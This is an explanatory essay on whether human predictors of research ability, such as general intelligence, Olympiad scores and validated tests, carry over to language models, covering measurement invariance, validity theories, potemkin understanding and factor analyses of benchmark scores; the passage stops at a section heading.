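# Why human predictors of research talent may not transfer to AI systems

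## How test scores predict research ability in people

Research ability is the capacity to produce new knowledge by finding a question worth answering and then answering it correctly. Nobody can observe it directly in an eighteen-year-old, so universities and employers forecast it from evidence such as exam marks, aptitude tests and contest results. These forecasts are often wrong about individuals, but they are more accurate than guessing because people who know more and reason better also tend to be better at research. Developers now give many of the same exams to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Whether a model's score predicts research ability as a person's does depends on why the forecast works in people, which psychologists have debated for more than a century.

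The vocabulary comes from psychometrics, the study of mental measurement. A *predictor* is a measurement used to forecast something else. The *criterion* is the outcome it should forecast, here success at research, which in practice is measured by a stand-in such as publications, citations or prizes. The *Assessment Glossary* from NCME, an American educational measurement body, defines a *construct* as the "concept or characteristic the test is designed to measure". For example, mathematical ability is a construct, and the mark on a mathematics exam is only evidence about it.

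*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation or use of a test score. The same test can therefore be more valid for one use than for another. For example, there may be excellent evidence that a school algebra exam measures what pupils have learned, but almost none that it predicts which of them will prove new theorems at age 40.

A *correlation* is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together across a group. If two measures correlate at 0.5, the best guess for someone one standard deviation above average on the first is half a standard deviation above average on the second. The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread, and in a bell-shaped distribution about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. A correlation always describes a particular group, so the same two measures can correlate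 strongly in one population and hardly at all in another, if people in the second differ for other reasons.

### The positive manifold

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look nothing alike. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold*, and it is one of the most reliable findings in their field. John Carroll re-analysed more than 400 studies from the twentieth century, including some by researchers who had reported no general ability, and found positive correlations in every one (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021, *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*). Most of this research takes place in rich countries, but *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports the same pattern in 217 Ecuadorian adults who took 11 tests, with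 all 55 pairwise correlations positive.

Scores on a wide range of tests correlate with each other at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, according to the review of human findings in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024). The correlations can be lower for particular sets of tests. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports a range of roughly 0.30 to 0.41 in UK Biobank, a very large British health study.

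Factor analysis is a statistical method that summarizes many scores with a few derived variables that account for their correlations. In mental tests, it finds one large factor, called the *general factor* or *g*, which accounts for about 40 to 50% of the variance, a measure of how much people's scores differ. The rest comes from narrower abilities such as memory or verbal skill, from skills specific to each test, and from chance. A test's *loading* is how strongly it correlates with the general factor.

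Deary and colleagues report that intelligence scores at age 11 have correlated as highly as 0.8 with national exam results at 16, and that intelligence scores correlate moderately with performance at work, somewhat more so in complex jobs. The tests that predict best are generally those with the highest loadings. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* cites the psychologist Arthur Jensen's analysis of a standard adult intelligence test, in which the parts with strong loadings generally predicted school grades and class rank well and the parts with weak loadings predicted them poorly. So the tests seem to predict mostly because of what they have in common.

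### Why abilities correlate in people

The oldest explanation for the correlations is a common cause. On this view, some property of a person, perhaps the speed or efficiency of the brain, affects performance on every mental task, so people who have more of it do better at all of them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with a set of mediocre thermometers. Their readings rise and fall together as they are carried from place to place, because temperature drives them all, and factor analysis of the readings recovers the temperature. Nobody has identified the corresponding quantity for intelligence. Van der Maas and colleagues, who favour a rival account, consider this the main objection to the theory, and Deary and colleagues also concede that the cause of the correlations is still unknown.

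Raymond Cattell's *investment theory* distinguishes fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised knowledge, which people accumulate. People invest their reasoning ability in learning, so a quick reasoner gains more from each lesson and knows more after ten years of lessons. The theory predicts that the link between reasoning and knowledge should be weaker among people who had very different chances to learn than among people whose chances were similar.

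Kvist and Gustafsson (2008), in *The relation between fluid intelligence and the general factor*, tested this by comparing groups with different cultural backgrounds. *Does Gf=g?* (2008), a summary of their results, reports that the prediction held. Fluid reasoning and the general factor were practically the same among people with similar learning experiences, but differed in more mixed populations. This suggests that a vocabulary score indicates reasoning ability to the extent that the test-takers had comparable opportunities to encounter the words.

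*Mutualism* does without a common cause altogether. Van der Maas and colleagues borrow their mathematics from ecology, where species in a habitat can help one another grow. Each ability xᵢ grows towards its own ceiling Kᵢ, and every other ability xⱼ gives it a push of strength Mᵢⱼ:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

where aᵢ is the ability's growth rate and the sum runs over all the other abilities. The ceilings are independent of one another, so no single thing makes a person good at everything. Correlations appear anyway. Take just two abilities, with the same push M in both directions. Growth stops when x₁ = K₁ + Mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + Mx₁. Solve the pair, give the two ceilings equal spread, and the final abilities correlate at 2M/(1 + M²). A modest push of 0.25 gives 0.47, squarely in the range that psychologists observe.

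Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017) compared the three accounts in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*. They tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 on vocabulary and matrix reasoning (completing abstract visual patterns), and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. If a common cause is the whole explanation, neither ability should directly affect growth in the other. Investment theory implies that good reasoners should gain more vocabulary, but that vocabulary should not affect growth in reasoning. Mutualism predicts effects in both directions, and the study found both. By the usual statistical measure, the mutualism model was about 20 million times more likely than either of the others to be the best of the three.

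That figure is less decisive than it sounds, because it comes from comparing three simple models on two tests given on two occasions. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same two-way influence in 227 children aged 6 to 8. Critics object that the general factor looks stable from about age three, whereas mutualism implies that it should build up through childhood; van der Maas and a colleague have disputed the premise. It seems safe to say that abilities strengthen one another, but much less safe to say that this produces the whole positive manifold. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that several mechanisms may operate together, including one from *sampling theory*, which holds that tests correlate because any two of them draw on some of the same basic mental processes.

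Correlations alone cannot show whether mutualism or a common cause produced them. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that a mutualism model in which abilities strengthen each other equally implies exactly the same correlations as a common-cause model with equal loadings. Which mechanism is correct hardly matters for forecasting within one population, but it matters a great deal when applying the forecast to a new kind of test-taker, because each mechanism requires different things to be true of that test-taker.

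Some of those things are so ordinary that people rarely mention them. A twenty-year-old has had a little over 100,000 waking hours, and even a very ambitious one can't add many more. People tend to forget facts they never use or connect to anything else. Schools within a country teach roughly the same material in roughly the same order. Under these conditions, someone who knows a lot of chemistry is probably good at learning it.

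A knowledge test is a good measure of how fast people learn only when their exposure to the material varies less than their learning rate. Suppose, as a simplification, that what someone knows is their learning rate multiplied by their exposure, and that the two vary independently. If the standard deviation of exposure on a logarithmic scale is a third that of learning rate, knowledge correlates with learning rate at 0.95. If it is three times that of learning rate, the correlation drops to 0.32, and the test mostly measures exposure.

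### From a test score to a forecast

The common-cause account gives the simplest arithmetic for a forecast. Suppose a test loads 0.8 on general ability, research success loads 0.6 on it, and nothing else connects the two. Then the correlation between test and research is the product of the loadings:

0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

If a person scores 2 standard deviations above average on the test, the best guess for their general ability is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 standard deviations above average, and the best guess for their research is 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96, or about 1. The loadings, 0.8 for the test and 0.6 for research, are invented. The four tests in the UK Biobank analysis had loadings between 0.53 and 0.79, ignoring sign, so a test with a loading of 0.8 would be very good.

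Individual results still vary widely around the forecast. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 14 in 100 people with that excellent score will be below-average researchers. An admissions committee can accept these errors because it picks many people and only needs to be right on average.

In this chain, the test score affects the research forecast only through the estimate of general ability. If a candidate gains a full standard deviation on the test by hiring a coach and drilling on old papers, while their general ability stays the same, the formula will raise the research forecast by 0.48, when the correct change is zero. In another population, the test might still measure something very consistently, with a loading of 0.8, but that something might have no bearing on research. The product is then 0.8 × 0 = 0, so the score no longer predicts research ability, even though the test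 is the same.

Mutualism, the theory that abilities strengthen one another as people grow up, gives a different reason for the same caution. On this theory, 0.48 merely summarises the result of years of that process, and it holds for people who developed that way.

### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

Few data sets follow the same people from school to mid-career, so there is little direct evidence on how test scores relate to later research. Some of the best comes from mathematics. Each country can send up to six school students to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest with six problems worth seven points each. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced the doctorates, publications, citations and honours of the 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000.

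The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. After controlling for country and year, each additional point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. A score one standard deviation higher was therefore associated with about an 11 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate, against an overall rate of 22%. Points on the hardest problems were more predictive than points on the easy ones. Scores predicted these outcomes even though national contests had already filtered the contestants severely, and one might have expected the remaining differences between them to be noise.

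The gap widens at the very top. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that a gold medallist is fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten department. The exact multiple is unreliable because the comparison involves only 145 gold medallists with doctorates and a handful of Fields Medals, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to luck.

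Olympiad scores predict success in mathematical research even though the contest has little in common with the job. Olympiad problems have known solutions, and contestants must find them within hours, without books or colleagues. Mathematicians also have to form concepts and decide what might be true, which the contest does not require. Something other than similarity to research must therefore explain much of the scores' predictive power. It may be general ability, a taste for mathematics, or the opportunities that a medal brings, and a correlation alone cannot distinguish between them.

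The prediction also depends on the contestant's country. At the same IMO score, participants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than those from high-income countries, and were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate. Weaker universities and better-paid work elsewhere could explain this. Agarwal and Gaule also consider that contestants in poorer countries may train harder for the contest itself, in which case the same score would indicate less ability. This would violate *measurement invariance*, the condition that test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of each score whatever group they belong to.

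A follow-up study, *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024), matched participants in five science Olympiads to the winners of 126 major scientific prizes. Its results suggest that predictive power varies even among similar contests. About one IMO gold medallist in 56 had won such a prize, but the study found only one winner from the chemistry Olympiad and none from biology. The biology contest began only in 1990, which explains part of the difference, but the chemistry contest dates from 1968. The study also cites Finnish army data in which scoring in the top tenth on an intelligence test raised the chance of becoming an inventor by 2 to 3 percentage points, from an average of 1%. This is a large relative increase, but the great majority of high scorers still did not become inventors.

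### How a language model is made and tested

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Ilić and Gignac give examples of small and older models with 355 million to 7.3 billion parameters. Before training, the weights are arbitrary and the output is gibberish.

*Pretraining* comes first. Software splits a vast collection of text into short pieces called tokens. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of such steps, the model can continue almost any kind of text, which requires it to encode a great deal of grammar, fact and argument.

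Later training makes this model that continues text more useful. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm changes the weights to make highly rated attempts more likely. The ratings may come from people or from another model. For mathematics and programming, they often come from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, which makes practice in those subjects easy to run on a very large scale. Developers then usually freeze the weights before release. What a user tells the model during a task is added to the text it is working from and normally doesn't change the weights.

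Developers and outside researchers compare models using *benchmarks*, each a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Some resemble school exams, while others require the model to write a working program or identify the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Longer tasks require an *agent*, which is a model inside a *harness*, the software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out. An agent's score therefore depends on the model, the harness and the budget together.

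Benchmark scores tend to correlate positively across models, much as test scores do across people. But Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that models are not a sample from a natural population. Engineers design each model to improve on the last and train different models on overlapping text, and laboratories optimise for benchmarks they already know. A person must divide 100,000 waking hours between chemistry and everything else, whereas pretraining can give a model more chemistry than anyone could read in a lifetime, along with more law, history and medicine.

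## What must hold before a human test means the same thing for a model

A contestant who has drilled on old Olympiad problems can outscore an abler one who hasn't, and a model can train on far more old problems than any contestant. If the two had equal ability, the difference in their scores would violate measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, state the condition in the form that William Meredith gave it in 1993. If X is the score, ξ the ability and g the group, a test is invariant when, for every score x, every ability and every group,

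F(x | ξ, g) = F(x | ξ)

where F is the probability of scoring x or lower. An examiner who already knew a test-taker's ability would learn nothing more about the likely score from hearing which group the test-taker belongs to.

Invariance allows the groups to differ in average ability. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial on detecting biased questions, gives an example in which two groups' total scores differ significantly even though no question is biased. So whether a model outscores most students or matches them, its total score does not show whether invariance holds.

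### How researchers test for invariance

To test for invariance, researchers compare how the test behaves in each group. The simplest measurement model for question i is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where the intercept αᵢ is the expected score at average ability, the loading λᵢ is how strongly the score depends on ability, and εᵢ is everything else. Suppose the loading is 0.8 in both groups, but the intercept is 0 for people and 1 for models, perhaps because the models trained on many similar questions. A model of average ability then scores 1. An examiner who applies the human values will put its ability at 1/0.8 = 1.25 standard deviations above average.

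Researchers test for invariance in steps. They first check that the measurement model fits each group separately. They then constrain the loadings to be equal across groups, then the intercepts, then the residual variances, and check at each step whether the fit gets clearly worse. Equal loadings are enough to study how scores relate to other variables within each group, but comparing an AI model's level with a person's also requires equal intercepts.

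A second method, *differential item functioning*, checks whether individual questions favour one group. It compares how often test-takers from the two groups answer a question correctly when their scores on the rest of the test match. It cannot detect training that has raised a model's score equally on every question, because the matching counts the whole gain as ability.

### Personality questionnaires

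The best-known failures come from personality research. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, an extension of the workshop paper *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* Their first questionnaire had 50 statements, including opposites such as being extraverted and being introverted. People who agree with one usually disagree with the other. On the five-point scale, the average tendency to agree with both was close to zero among about a million people who had answered online, compared with 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for the other two models. GPT-4's figure was higher than 89% of people's, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

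In a second experiment, each model answered a 60-item questionnaire 100 times, each time as a different character. People's answers to this questionnaire fall into five groups, the "Big Five" personality traits, but no model's answers did. The human measurement model fitted the models' answers so badly that the researchers could not begin the stepwise comparison. Standard reliability statistics were still good, reaching 0.94 for Llama 2, so consistent scores do not guarantee that a test measures the same thing in a model as in people. In the 2026 paper, Sühr and colleagues add that, for an item about being inventive, open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variance in people's answers and about 6% in GPT-4's.

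These results bear only indirectly on exams. The variation came from asking the same model repeatedly or giving it different characters to play, whereas a forecast of research ability has to distinguish between models. More importantly, questionnaires rely on self-description, which may be the part that fails. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) replaced the human traits with 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. The answers of 25 models formed five reliable factors, but the models' scores on those factors had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behaviour.

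A strong common factor in models' questionnaire answers may be unrelated to the traits the questionnaires are meant to measure. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models and found that one component explained 47.1% of the variance in their scores (*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, 2026). This component seemed to reflect both how readily a model attributes inner experiences to itself and how far it gives socially desirable answers.

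The personality results are a good reason not to assume invariance, but they don't show that it fails for a test of chemistry or mathematics. A model may describe itself as cautious without being so, whereas an exam scores whether it actually solves a problem, such as a differential equation.

### Ability tests

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The study used a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam that more than 4,800 people had taken. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took both tests 20 times. The newer three were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

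Students and chatbots had similar averages on the chemistry test, about 71% and 76%, but they tended to miss different questions. Chatbots were right 98% of the time on one question, compared with 48% for students, but only 24% of the time on another, compared with 66% for students. After using regression to match students and chatbots on the rest of the test, the researchers flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 entrance-exam questions.

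Twenty runs of one chatbot resemble each other much more than twenty students do, so the significance tests probably overstate the evidence. Both of the tests the chatbots took included figures, and some of their errors may come from misreading an image. But gaps of 40 or 50 percentage points are too large to explain as noise.

According to research reviewed in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests. Invariance can fail even when only the language changes. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares models' answers to the same questions in English and in other languages. On average, 48.3% of the questions in MGSM, a school mathematics benchmark, functioned differently from their English versions, as did 31.8%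 of those in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. For these questions, the chance of a correct answer typically shifted by about 38 percentage points.

This means a chatbot and a student who both score 76% in chemistry probably know different parts of the subject. Total scores can still be useful for comparing models with each other.

### The charge of an "ontological error"

Sühr and colleagues (2026) go further. They argue that treating an AI model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait is an *ontological error*, a mistake about what exists, unless researchers first re-establish the measurement model for the new kind of test-taker. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the arm has no pulse to measure.

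A human test may not mean the same thing for a model, for two separate reasons. The loadings and intercepts that link test scores to the trait were estimated from a sample of people, and a model does not belong to that population. The trait itself may also not transfer, because psychologists derived it from regularities in human behaviour that models may lack. Correlations with other benchmarks are weak evidence against either problem. A new "intelligence" benchmark may correlate with older ones only because all of them reflect a model's size and the amount of its training data.

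The same doubt applies when comparing two models. MMLU contains 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so training a model on law will raise its overall average much more than training it on chemistry. Sühr and colleagues remark that it would be absurd to say the law training had raised the model's general intelligence.

This is convincing as a claim about who has to supply the evidence, but the robot arm is a weaker analogy for exams than for personality questionnaires. The arm has no pulse, while a model that passes a calculus exam has answered calculus questions. The error is to conclude that the model can also do whatever people who pass calculus exams can usually do. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, although they argue that such rankings are stable across tasks only when the models were trained on the same data.

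### Three accounts of validity

How to justify that next step depends on what makes a test valid, and philosophers of psychology disagree about what does. Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts of validity in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*.

In Denny Borsboom's 2004 *causal account*, a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A reasoning benchmark would then be valid only if models have an internal reasoning ability that produces their answers. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding at present. Researchers studying the inner workings of models have found mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition, but the evidence for anything as broad as reasoning is fragmentary.

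Samuel Messick and Michael Kane developed the *inferential account*, in which validity is a property of each interpretation or use of a score, not of the test itself. Freiesleben complains that this account gives researchers little help in working out what the construct is.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published the oldest account, which is also Freiesleben's favourite, in 1955. On this account, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a *nomological network*, a web of lawful relations to other constructs and to observable things. For example, reasoning should correlate with working memory and be roughly independent of emotional intelligence. Researchers validate a reasoning test by checking that its scores show these relations, without having to claim anything about inner mechanisms. The method also suits models unusually well, because psychologists struggle to get the same people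 to sit dozens of tests, while a model can take as many as researchers want to run.

Choosing the network is difficult. Freiesleben would start from the human one, so that words like "reasoning" keep their ordinary meaning, and revise it if necessary. Some of the studies he cites suggest that models with excellent reasoning scores have poor working memory. If that pattern holds, either one of the tests is bad or the two abilities don't go together in models, and the correlation alone doesn't show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, which is sensible while benchmarks are immature. But a researcher who keeps rebuilding the tests until models show the human pattern has assumed that the human network applies to models instead of testing whether it does.

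All three accounts require evidence from models, so the dispute between them matters less for forecasting research than it might seem. In Freiesleben's example, someone who picks a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score should first check that the score correlates with skill at tax forms. The inferential account fits forecasting most directly, since a forecast is a use of a score. The causal account becomes important when conditions change, because a correlation between a score and research success has a good chance of surviving a new training method if the two share a real cause, but there is no such assurance if no cause is known.

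### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why teachers can infer a lot about a student's understanding from a few exam questions. Of the countless possible ways to misunderstand a concept, people show only a few. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions expose the mistake.

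The formal version starts with the set 𝒳 of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation* is a function f that assigns 1 to each string it counts as valid and 0 to each it counts as invalid. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. Write F_h for the set of interpretations that people can have and F_l for the set that language models can have. A *keystone* S is a smallest set of strings with this property:

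if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers every question in the keystone set S correctly must have understood the concept. A model has *potemkin understanding* if its interpretation of the concept, f, matches the correct interpretation, f\*, on every question in S but differs from it elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

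Take just three strings, and suppose that people either understand haiku or believe in 5-8-5:

| Interpretation | The definition "5-7-5" | A 5-7-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Mistaken person | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Possible model | accepts | rejects | accepts |

The definition alone is a keystone for people, because everyone who accepts it also classifies both poems correctly. A model might give any of the eight possible combinations of answers. In four of them it accepts the definition, and in three of those four it misclassifies at least one poem.

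Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that human keystones are valid for models if F_l = F_h, meaning that models and people can misunderstand a concept in the same ways. Strictly, F_l only needs to lie inside F_h, so that models have no misunderstandings that people lack. They also concede that a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on further questions of the same kind. But the score doesn't support the same inference about other uses of the concept, which make up almost all of research.

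To measure how often it breaks, they tested seven models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological biases. Each model first defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. If a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to decide whether given examples were genuine, produce an example under constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

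The models failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. Failure rates on production ranged from 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62% for Qwen2-VL. On classification, the models got about 27% of the examples wrong. The paper reports this as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1. The forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that the doubling inflates the numbers. The doubling does make them easy to misread, but 27% is still a high error rate for a yes-or-no question about a concept that the model has just defined.

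A more serious objection is that a definition may not be a keystone for people either, since students also recite definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with a simulation in which a model must also classify several examples correctly to pass. This improved the results only modestly. However, they then counted a model as understanding the concept only if it got ten further answers right, and a test-taker who is right 95% of the time would do that only about 60% of the time. As evidence that people wouldn't fail the same tasks, they offer examples of errors that no competent person would make, which is weaker evidence than a human error rate on the same questions.

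The researchers also tested whether models were consistent. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query which it was. Across nine models, this time including OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, the two answers disagreed about 11% of the time, or 0.22 on the doubled scale. They disagreed in about 32% of cases for GPT-4o and fewer than 2% for o3-mini. A broader automated test, in which models wrote, answered and graded new questions related to MMLU questions they had got right, gave a doubled rate of 0.62 overall. On that test o3-mini scored 0.66, no better than average, despite its consistency on the first.

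All these models are at least a year and a half old, so the rates may not hold for current ones. *PotARCin* (2026), which applies the same idea to abstract visual puzzles, still finds large gaps between how well five frontier models solve a puzzle and how well they use its rule in other ways. The argument does not depend on any particular rate, because a short test shows understanding only if few test-takers pass it without understanding.

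### The predictive defence

For forecasting alone, a predictor doesn't have to measure the same construct in models as in people, or any construct with a name, as long as models with higher scores do better research. Suppose every model applied concepts 30 percentage points less accurately than it defined them. All of them would have potemkin understanding, but the definition test would still rank them perfectly on application. Similarly, even if benchmark scores reflect little more than size and training data, they may still forecast research well, because size and training data may matter for research.

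Ranking models does not require invariance between people and models. But without it, the success of Olympiad medallists cannot support a forecast about models, because the same score may mean something different for a model. Human norms cannot be used to interpret a model's score either. Even if scores and research success correlate at 0.9 among models, a model that matches a doctoral student's score might complete far fewer research projects than the student. Putting both on one scale would require that people and models with the same score have the same expected research success.

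A well-regarded human test can fail to predict a model's behaviour, even if we don't assume that its scores mean the same thing for models as for people. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality and compared the scores with the models' behaviour in realistic tasks. The scores were moderately reliable but did not align with behaviour, and some correlated with it negatively. These tests were questionnaires, not exams, so the findings don't imply that mathematics exams would fail in the same way.

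The defence first needs to show that test scores correlate with research performance, measured independently of the test. Contreras found that models' self-descriptions of their responsiveness, roughly the quality of being a good assistant, correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other AI models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. If AI graders judge the research, a high correlation might similarly reflect preferences that the graders share with the models under test.

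Validating a human test for models also requires testing enough of them. The best of Contreras's five correlations with human ratings was 0.40, for verbosity, but with 25 models the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Models that share a developer or training data add less information than the same number of independent models.

Finally, the correlation has to hold among the models someone is choosing between. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Suppose test scores correlate with release date at 0.9, research success correlates with release date at 0.8, and nothing else connects scores to research success. Across a collection of old and new models, scores and research success will correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Among models released at the same time, the correlation will be zero, so the test would not help a laboratory choose between this month's two best models.

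## Whether abilities rise and fall together across models

In people, exam scores help predict research success partly because both depend on the general factor. If models also have a general factor, a good score on one kind of task is evidence of ability on quite different tasks, possibly including research. Researchers have looked for one by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Release date can make benchmarks look more closely related than they are, just as it can make a benchmark look like a good predictor of research success.

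### How the statistics work

Factor analysis relies on a rule already used for forecasts: if a single common factor is the only thing connecting two tests, their correlation is the product of their loadings on it. Suppose the first of three tests correlates at 0.72 with the second and 0.63 with the third, while the second and third correlate at 0.56. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 reproduce all three correlations, because 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance that the factor accounts for. For the first test that share is 81%, and the other 19% is specific to that test or due to chance.

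With more tests, one factor rarely reproduces every correlation. If two mathematics tests correlate more closely than their loadings imply, the analyst can add a second factor that affects only those two. Once there are several factors, many sets of loadings fit the data equally well, so analysts pick one that is easy to interpret. The number of factors and their names therefore depend partly on judgement.

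*Principal component analysis* is simpler than factor analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of test scores that varies most across test-takers. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variance while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Unlike factor analysis, this method does not separate what the tests share from what is specific to each, so one erratic test can dominate a component. To decide which components to take seriously, analysts often compare them with the components of random data of the same size, a check known as *parallel analysis*.

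The first component's share of the variance depends on how many tests there are. If k tests all correlate with each other at r, the share is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With r = 0.5, this gives 75% for two tests, 60% for five and 51% for forty, so a high percentage means less when it comes from only a few tests.

### What researchers have found

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variance, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and core language modelling (predicting the next token). The correlations between these factors ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. Larger models tended to score higher on all three, but models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at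 language modelling. The three-factor model fitted rather poorly, which the researchers attributed to the small sample. The effective sample was smaller than 29, because four of the models were different sizes of GPT-3.

Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample of 591 models and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Krakauer reports that they found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. They thought it resembled people's crystallised knowledge and found little evidence of fluid reasoning, so they called it achievement instead of intelligence.

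Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 benchmarks and extracted eight factors, including long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. The factors barely changed when the researchers left out 30% of the models at random. Finding eight factors is consistent with a general factor, because Maimon and colleagues require their factors to be uncorrelated and look for ones that are easy to name, which tends to spread any general ability across several of them. Burnell and colleagues allowed their factors to correlate and found that they did.

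Maimon and colleagues also compared their factors with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Across 13 models, the average of the eight factor scores correlated with the Arena ratings at 0.73. A plain average of the benchmark scores correlated more strongly, at about 0.86, and a single benchmark that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles reached about 0.97. The last figure is partly luck, because it is the highest of 44 correlations computed on only 13 models. Still, the factors did not help predict the Arena ratings, though they may be useful for describing how models differ.

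In *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues compared six possible factor structures using more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks. One structure had a separate, unlinked factor for each benchmark, for example, and another had only a general factor. They preferred a structure with a general factor plus a specific factor for each benchmark, because it was reasonably simple, fitted the correlations well and predicted answers they had held back. It was only the best of the structures they tried, though, and all six left links between individual questions unexplained.

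The general factor rose steadily with the number of parameters. Of the six specific factors, only the one for MMLU-Pro, a test heavy on knowledge, also rose substantially with size. The factor for following instructions depended on how developers had tuned the model, and the tuning that raised it most was associated with lower scores on the factor for MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories.

Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the leaderboard's models by the general factor, after adjusting for influences such as who had submitted each model. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. They conclude that noise strongly affects the leaderboard's top positions. These positions matter most to a laboratory choosing between leading models.

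The choice of benchmarks determines which factors an analysis can find. The research institute Ai2 analysed 100 models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions, and reported two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety, in *BenchMIRT* (2026). Ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a safety suite, and Ai2 acknowledges that another selection could have produced different dimensions. Similarly, a set of exam-like benchmarks cannot reveal a separate factor for research, even if one exists. If research ability depends mostly on something that exams don't measure, the general factor may look just as strong but be of little use for forecasting research ability.

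### One index and a component named after Claude

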